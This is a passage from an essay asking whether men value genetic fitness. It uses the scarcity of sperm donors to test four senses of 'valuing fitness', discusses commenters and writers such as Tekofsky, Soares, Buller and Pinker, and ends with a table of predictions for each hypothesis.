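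People also fail to do things they want to do. The critic in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* suggests that much of the gap between people's behaviour and their fitness may come from behaviour that serves no goal, and observes that very few people think they are fulfilling a goal when they watch short videos for hours. Similarly, a man might want more descendants but never get round to applying to a sperm bank, so the share of men who apply could be much smaller than the share who have the wish. On the generous Danish estimate, about one man in 25 applies to Cryos mainly to pass on his genes. That would mean 8 per cent of men have the wish if half of those who have it act on it, or 40 per cent if only a tenth do.

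Inertia explains a failure to act on a weak wish better than on a strong one, though. People who long for something and never pursue it usually regret it. Many men of sixty talk about a language they always meant to learn, but few seem to talk about donating sperm that way.

### Four ways to value fitness

The claim that men value their fitness could mean that they plan for it, that their motives happen to promote it, that they give it some weight, or that they want a few genetic children. The lack of sperm donors is strong evidence against the claim that men plan for their fitness, but hardly any evidence against the claim that they want a few genetic children.

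An explicit goal is an outcome that a person represents in thought and plans towards. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky imagines agents whose only explicit goal is fitness. They wouldn't have sex with birth control, and they would give up sweets if sweets became bad for their fitness. A man could plan like this without knowing any biology, because his goal could be "as many descendants as possible". A man with this goal would at least find out whether a sperm bank would take him. The argument therefore refutes the idea that fitness is most men's chief explicit goal.

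An implicit goal is an outcome that a person's motives reliably serve although the person does not represent it. For example, in an essay in defence of human fitness maximisers, Tekofsky argued that most people would take a pill that made them crave only the foods their bodies need. One commenter would take it to lose weight and enjoy life more, and had not considered that a longer life might allow more children. The pill could still raise the commenter's fitness.

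Whether fitness is an implicit goal depends on how reliably people's motives have to serve it. Hunger, lust and love of children served it well among foragers, but the same motives now lead people to buy contraceptives rather than donate sperm. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* quotes a passage in which Soares points out that people didn't start having sex for the sake of fitness once they could reason about it, and invented condoms instead. If an implicit goal has to survive that sort of change, fitness isn't one, but non-donation is irrelevant if the motives only had to serve fitness in the conditions where they evolved. Most people still have children, so the motives still serve fitness, though less reliably than before.

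A man may also give fitness some weight among the other things he cares about. The sperm-bank argument can't rule this out, but it puts a tighter upper limit on that weight than birth rates do. In the discussion of *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, a commenter called cubefox pointed out that most couples in rich countries could have more than five children but have fewer than 1.5 on average, and concluded that people's desire for offspring is very weak. But raising a child costs so much that a couple who stop at two might value a third at $100,000 and still be right to stop. Donating sperm costs far less, so refusing to do it puts a much tighter upper limit on how much a man values another child, though only one whom somebody else brings up.

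### Wanting two children and not fifty

A man who wants two children has a real value that guides what he does. He may turn down a job abroad, pay for fertility treatment and grieve if it fails. Suppose his first child is worth $300,000 to him, his second $200,000, his third $2,000, and each one after that half as much as the one before. If he already has two, ten more from a sperm bank are worth just under $4,000 to him, and he won't go to $5,000 worth of trouble for them. If he is childless and expects to remain so, the first ten are worth over $500,000, and he will donate gladly, provided these values also apply to children he doesn't raise. Some of the men whom Cryos rejected seem to have felt this way. The father's refusal therefore doesn't show that he never cared about having genetic children.

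Fitness has no such diminishing returns. In a population of constant size, where men average two surviving children each, a father of two leaves his genes about as common as they were. A father of fifty leaves 25 times as many copies, so selection favours him. A man who wants no more than two children wants to be a parent, to have an heir, or to see his family continue, and none of these goals is the same as maximising his fitness.

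PashaKamyshev, another commenter on Soares's post, defended small families by arguing that parents may doubt they could give four children the money, knowledge and looks needed to find partners. Like the similar reply to Symons, this gives a man no reason to turn down children whom other people will raise. PashaKamyshev also suggested that men may tend more than women to maximise the number of their offspring and settle for adequate quality, while women do the reverse. If that were right, sperm banks would suit men well, because donating could give them many offspring.

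### Tekofsky's defence and the tests it met

Soares asked his readers whether they would give up their enjoyment of beautiful sights for a mental module that served their fitness equally well. If they worried that this would make them less attractive to partners, he would adjust their attractiveness too. He expected them to refuse. Shoshannah Tekofsky replied in an essay that she has since retitled *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*. She thought people refuse because the offer sounds like brain surgery by a stranger. In her alternative, a genie has found your perfect mate, but the mate will die in convulsions if ever exposed to fine art. She claimed that the vast majority of single people would want to meet this person.

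Perhaps people would accept the genie's offer, but a perfect mate also offers love and company. Accepting would show at most that they care more about a partner than about art, and wouldn't show why they want the partner.

Tekofsky argued that people don't have to feel like optimisers to be optimisers. She also predicted that people who arrange their lives around having children will soon be the majority, because sex drive and status no longer produce many births. A commenter replied that this prediction was about what selection will favour and didn't show that anyone alive now comes close to maximising fitness.

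Tekofsky wouldn't accept Soares's most extreme offer, which was to die at once and let something else use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible. She wrote that refusing made her "a bit of a mediocre IGF optimizer", and that this was when she noticed her confusion about the definition.

When Tekofsky withdrew her claim, she explained that she had been using "optimiser" in its everyday sense, in which a student who studies every waking moment except for one evening a week with a partner is still optimising for grades. A strict optimiser would keep that evening only if it helped the grades. She still reported something like a conscious drive towards fitness. Since her first pregnancy, she had felt part of an organism that spans generations, and her own needs had come to seem secondary to those of her bloodline. But she had also told Soares's readers that she did not care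 about all her genes equally, and that her mediocre eyesight was not part of the bloodline she identified with. A fitness maximiser would mind passing on poor eyesight only if it meant fewer descendants.

A commenter on the essay proposed two ways to tell whether someone like Tekofsky is pursuing fitness. One is to see whether the person keeps searching creatively and open-endedly for new ways to greatly increase it. People will take an obvious opportunity to have another child, and they will stop a rock from hitting the child they have, but they mostly don't try to invent ways to have more descendants. The commenter allowed that such thinking may have taken too much effort for our ancestors, which would explain why selection didn't favour people who did it, but sperm banks are a very effective method that is now easy to find.

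An advantage of the search test is that a person doesn't need to be clever to pass it. Another commenter imagined a mutation that made a man care only about reproduction but left his intelligence average. He would miss the best strategies, just as a chess program designed only to win can lose to a better one. But he would keep looking, and would switch methods as soon as someone showed him a better one. Jonathan Meijer, who kept finding new clinics, countries and aliases, comes closer to passing than anyone else in the record, although he would still have stopped for a partner.

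The other test concerns cousins. If Tekofsky's feeling for her bloodline came from a wish for fitness, the commenter argued, she would have felt the same way before her pregnancy, only less strongly, about her cousins and their children. The commenter put the strength at about one eighth for a cousin and one sixteenth for a cousin's child. Those fractions are their relatedness to her. Her own child's is one half, so a cousin should count for a quarter as much as her child, and a cousin's child for an eighth. If she would spend up to $40,000 to save her own child, she should spend up to $10,000 to save a cousin and $5,000 to save a cousin's child, provided all three had equal prospects of reproducing.

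The commenter thought that a feeling that began during pregnancy looked much more like a mother's care for her child. Selection may have produced that care because it spread genes, "but that doesn't make them your reasons". This seems right, although the timing alone doesn't prove it. Even a fitness maximiser would change her behaviour when she became pregnant, because a baby depends on her far more than her cousins do. The test has to be what she would choose if her help did the baby and each cousin equal good.

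### The child without DNA

If Anyone Builds It describes a hypothetical treatment that prevents every illness by replacing a child's DNA with other machinery. Yudkowsky and Soares use it to try to separate love of children from the wish to spread genes. They stipulate that the treatment is safe and doesn't change the child's personality. They expect it to become ubiquitous once it is cheap and reliable, because people have always accepted technologies that give them more of what they like.

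The critic in *The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that selection acts on heritable traits, not on molecules. On that view, parents who pass on their traits through some material other than DNA are still propagating their genes. TurnTrout had made a related point in the 2022 discussion. All our ancestors passed on their traits through DNA, so their history fits "spread your DNA" and "spread the information in your DNA" equally well, and we can't use it to determine which standard a parent would have to care about.

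Whether the treatment lowers anyone's fitness therefore depends on what the treated child's own children will inherit, which the thought experiment doesn't specify. If the new machinery copies the child's inherited variants and passes them on, a fitness maximiser would accept the treatment for the sake of healthier descendants. If everyone treated gets identical machinery, a fitness maximiser would refuse, because the grandchildren would resemble their grandparents no more than a stranger's grandchildren would. Tekofsky drew roughly the same line, since she wouldn't mind if her children moved to silicon but would mind a break in continuity. PashaKamyshev objected to children without genomes altogether, so at least one parent claims to care about the genome itself.

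A better experiment would keep the DNA but change its source. Suppose a treatment cures a child's illness but replaces the genes in the child's eggs or sperm with a stranger's. The child remains the same person, and the grandchildren will be healthy and loved but genetically unrelated to their grandparents. Many parents would probably agree if the illness meant a lifetime of pain, and hesitate if it were hay fever. A fitness maximiser would refuse in both cases, unless the illness itself made grandchildren unlikely, while a parent who cared nothing for genetic descent would agree in both. Parents who hesitate over hay fever would be giving genetic descent some weight, and how severe the illness had to be before they agreed would show how much.

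### Can a man want fitness without knowing it?

Men may want to spread their genes but conceal it, even from themselves. In the discussion of *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Martin Randall argued that Soares's hypothetical offers can't rule this out. A person who said they would give up enjoying art for the sake of fitness would probably be worse off for it in our culture, so a real fitness maximiser would say no. Since people are imperfect liars, it might do even better to believe its own denial and avoid examining its motives. Alex Flint replied that people can still be honest with themselves about what they want.

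Randall's point weakens all evidence from what people say about themselves, including what donors tell researchers. It weakens the sperm-bank argument much less, because a man can donate privately. If most men secretly wanted descendants, many should be donating at banks that promise anonymity, even while telling their friends they never would.

PashaKamyshev offered another explanation of how men could want to maximise their fitness and still not donate sperm. Civilisation may be an agreement among people who want this to give up the more aggressive methods, so that a man holds back because others would regard him as a cheat. That might explain the restraint of a ruler or a billionaire, but it explains the ordinary man's restraint poorly, since sperm banks advertise for donors and set the limits themselves. PashaKamyshev added that the fear of cheating may misfire in modern conditions and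 put some people off having any children. The supposed wish could then explain both having children and not having them, and no behaviour could count against it. Flint warned more generally that our behaviour fits so many possible sets of values that we can explain it as the pursuit of almost anything. We can then partly make the explanation true, as people do who decide when young that they want money.

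In a similar dispute among psychologists, David Buller's essay *DeFreuding Evolutionary Psychology*, which Ed Hagen reprints with his replies in *Response to Buller*, distinguishes two kinds of unconscious process. The first is an ordinary motive that a person fails to recognise, as when Pat is jealous of Kim's flirtation with Leslie without realising it. The second is the kind of processing Pat's brain does when it compares the images from two eyes to judge how far away Kim is. Nobody would say that Pat has a secret wish about those images. A hidden wish for fitness would have to be an unrecognised motive, like the jealousy.

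Buller quotes the psychologist David Buss, who asked in 1995, before Pinker's 1997 article, why men were not "all lined up to give donations to sperm banks" if their goal was fitness. Buller turns the question against psychologists who had proposed that people unconsciously want several parts of fitness, such as a mate with good genes, rather than fitness itself. Robin Baker and Mark Bellis had suggested that a man who "accidentally" slips out of a condom is following an unconscious reproductive programme. Buller asks why men don't slip out more often if they have such a programme, and why women don't forget more of their pills.

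One possible defence is that the mechanism behind the hidden wish responds only to ancestral cues, and so can't recognise a condom or a sperm bank. Buller replied that selection would have favoured minds that turned to general reasoning whenever the specialised mechanism kept failing. Hagen denied that evolution can produce any general-purpose adaptation. We don't need to settle this dispute to assess the defence. If the mechanism can't recognise a sperm bank and the goal never enters the man's reasoning, then he only responds to certain cues, which is what the theory that people pursue proxies already claims.

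Hagen agreed that it is a mistake to infer people's motives from what their traits evolved to do, though he thought most evolutionary psychologists already knew this. He also thought people deny some of their real motives. He described three men who are angry with their partners. One says women shouldn't be out at night, another says his partner had promised to cook dinner, and the third admits he is jealous of his partner's friendship with another man. The first two may also be jealous. But Hagen called it nonsensical to say that they act from an unconscious desire to increase their fitness.

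We can describe how a man would behave if he guarded his partner only for the sake of fitness, so calling that desire "nonsensical" is too strong. He would stop caring whether she had affairs once she could have no more children and the ones they had were grown, while a jealous man would still care. Moulay Ismail behaved like a jealous man when he punished former concubines for adultery.

Hagen also objected that nobody can maximise fitness because an organism's fitness can only be known afterwards. The same reasoning would imply that nobody can aim at profit, since that is also known only later. To aim at fitness, a man needs only a rough estimate of how many descendants he will gain, and a sperm bank can give him that estimate.

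Buller traced the confusion to two senses of the phrase "in order to". When he goes to the freezer in order to get ice cream, the thought of ice cream is among the causes of his going. When a male lion kills cubs in order to bring their mother back into heat, the phrase means only that killing cubs had this effect in the past and so helped such lions reproduce. The lion need not think about the effect. "Men want sex in order to reproduce" is true in the sense that applies to the lion, but for most men, most of the time, the thought of reproducing is not among the causes of wanting sex.

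Pinker likewise warned readers of *Against Nature* not to mistake the metaphorical goals of genes for their own deepest motives. Genes, he wrote, are "a play within a play, not the interior monologue of the players". If the goals of genes were a parent's real motives, the parent's love would be a kind of hypocrisy. But Pinker argues that a selfish gene can build a selfless brain, just as a blueprint can specify a building that isn't blue. A man could still want fitness unconsciously, since people hide other wishes from themselves. To conclude that he does, we would first need to see him do things that love, lust and vanity don't explain, such as secretly visiting a sperm bank.

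### What each hypothesis predicts

Raising children is a poor test of these hypotheses, because a man might do it under any of them. Donating sperm distinguishes a wish for descendants from a wish to be a parent. This test works best combined with a measure of how much extra people would pay to have a child from their own egg and sperm when a donor's would be cheaper and just as likely to work. A man who would pay a lot for a related child to bring up, and nothing for one he will never meet, cares somewhat about his genes but is not maximising his fitness. He resembles Pinker's new mother, who wants to take home her own baby but doesn't want a dozen more. Helping kin is most revealing when the man hardly knows the relative, because affection can't then explain the help.

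| What the man wants | Donating sperm | Raising children | Helping kin | Paying for genetic parenthood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many descendants as possible, as his chief explicit goal | Applies early, pays if he has to, and looks for another route when a bank stops him | Does it only if it yields more descendants than other uses of his time | Helps according to relatedness and the effect on their reproduction, even if he hardly knows them | Pays until the money would produce more descendants elsewhere |
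| The same, unconsciously | Donates often, and says it is for money or to help | Follows the same pattern, and says he loves family life | Follows the same pattern, and calls it family feeling | Follows the same pattern, and says he wants a child of his own |
| Descendants, with some weight among other things | Donates if it is easy or well paid | Has slightly more children than he would for their company alone | Gives slightly more than affection explains | Pays a modest amount extra for each child |
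| A few genetic children | Donates if he expects no family, and loses interest after the first few children | Stops at a few | Has little interest in how many children they have | Pays a lot for the first or second child and little after that |
| Sex, status and children to care for, with no interest in relatedness | Donates for money, praise or curiosity | Raises children he is attached to, whether or not they are his | Helps people he is close to, whether or not they are related | Pays nothing extra if a donor would give him the same pregnancy and newborn |
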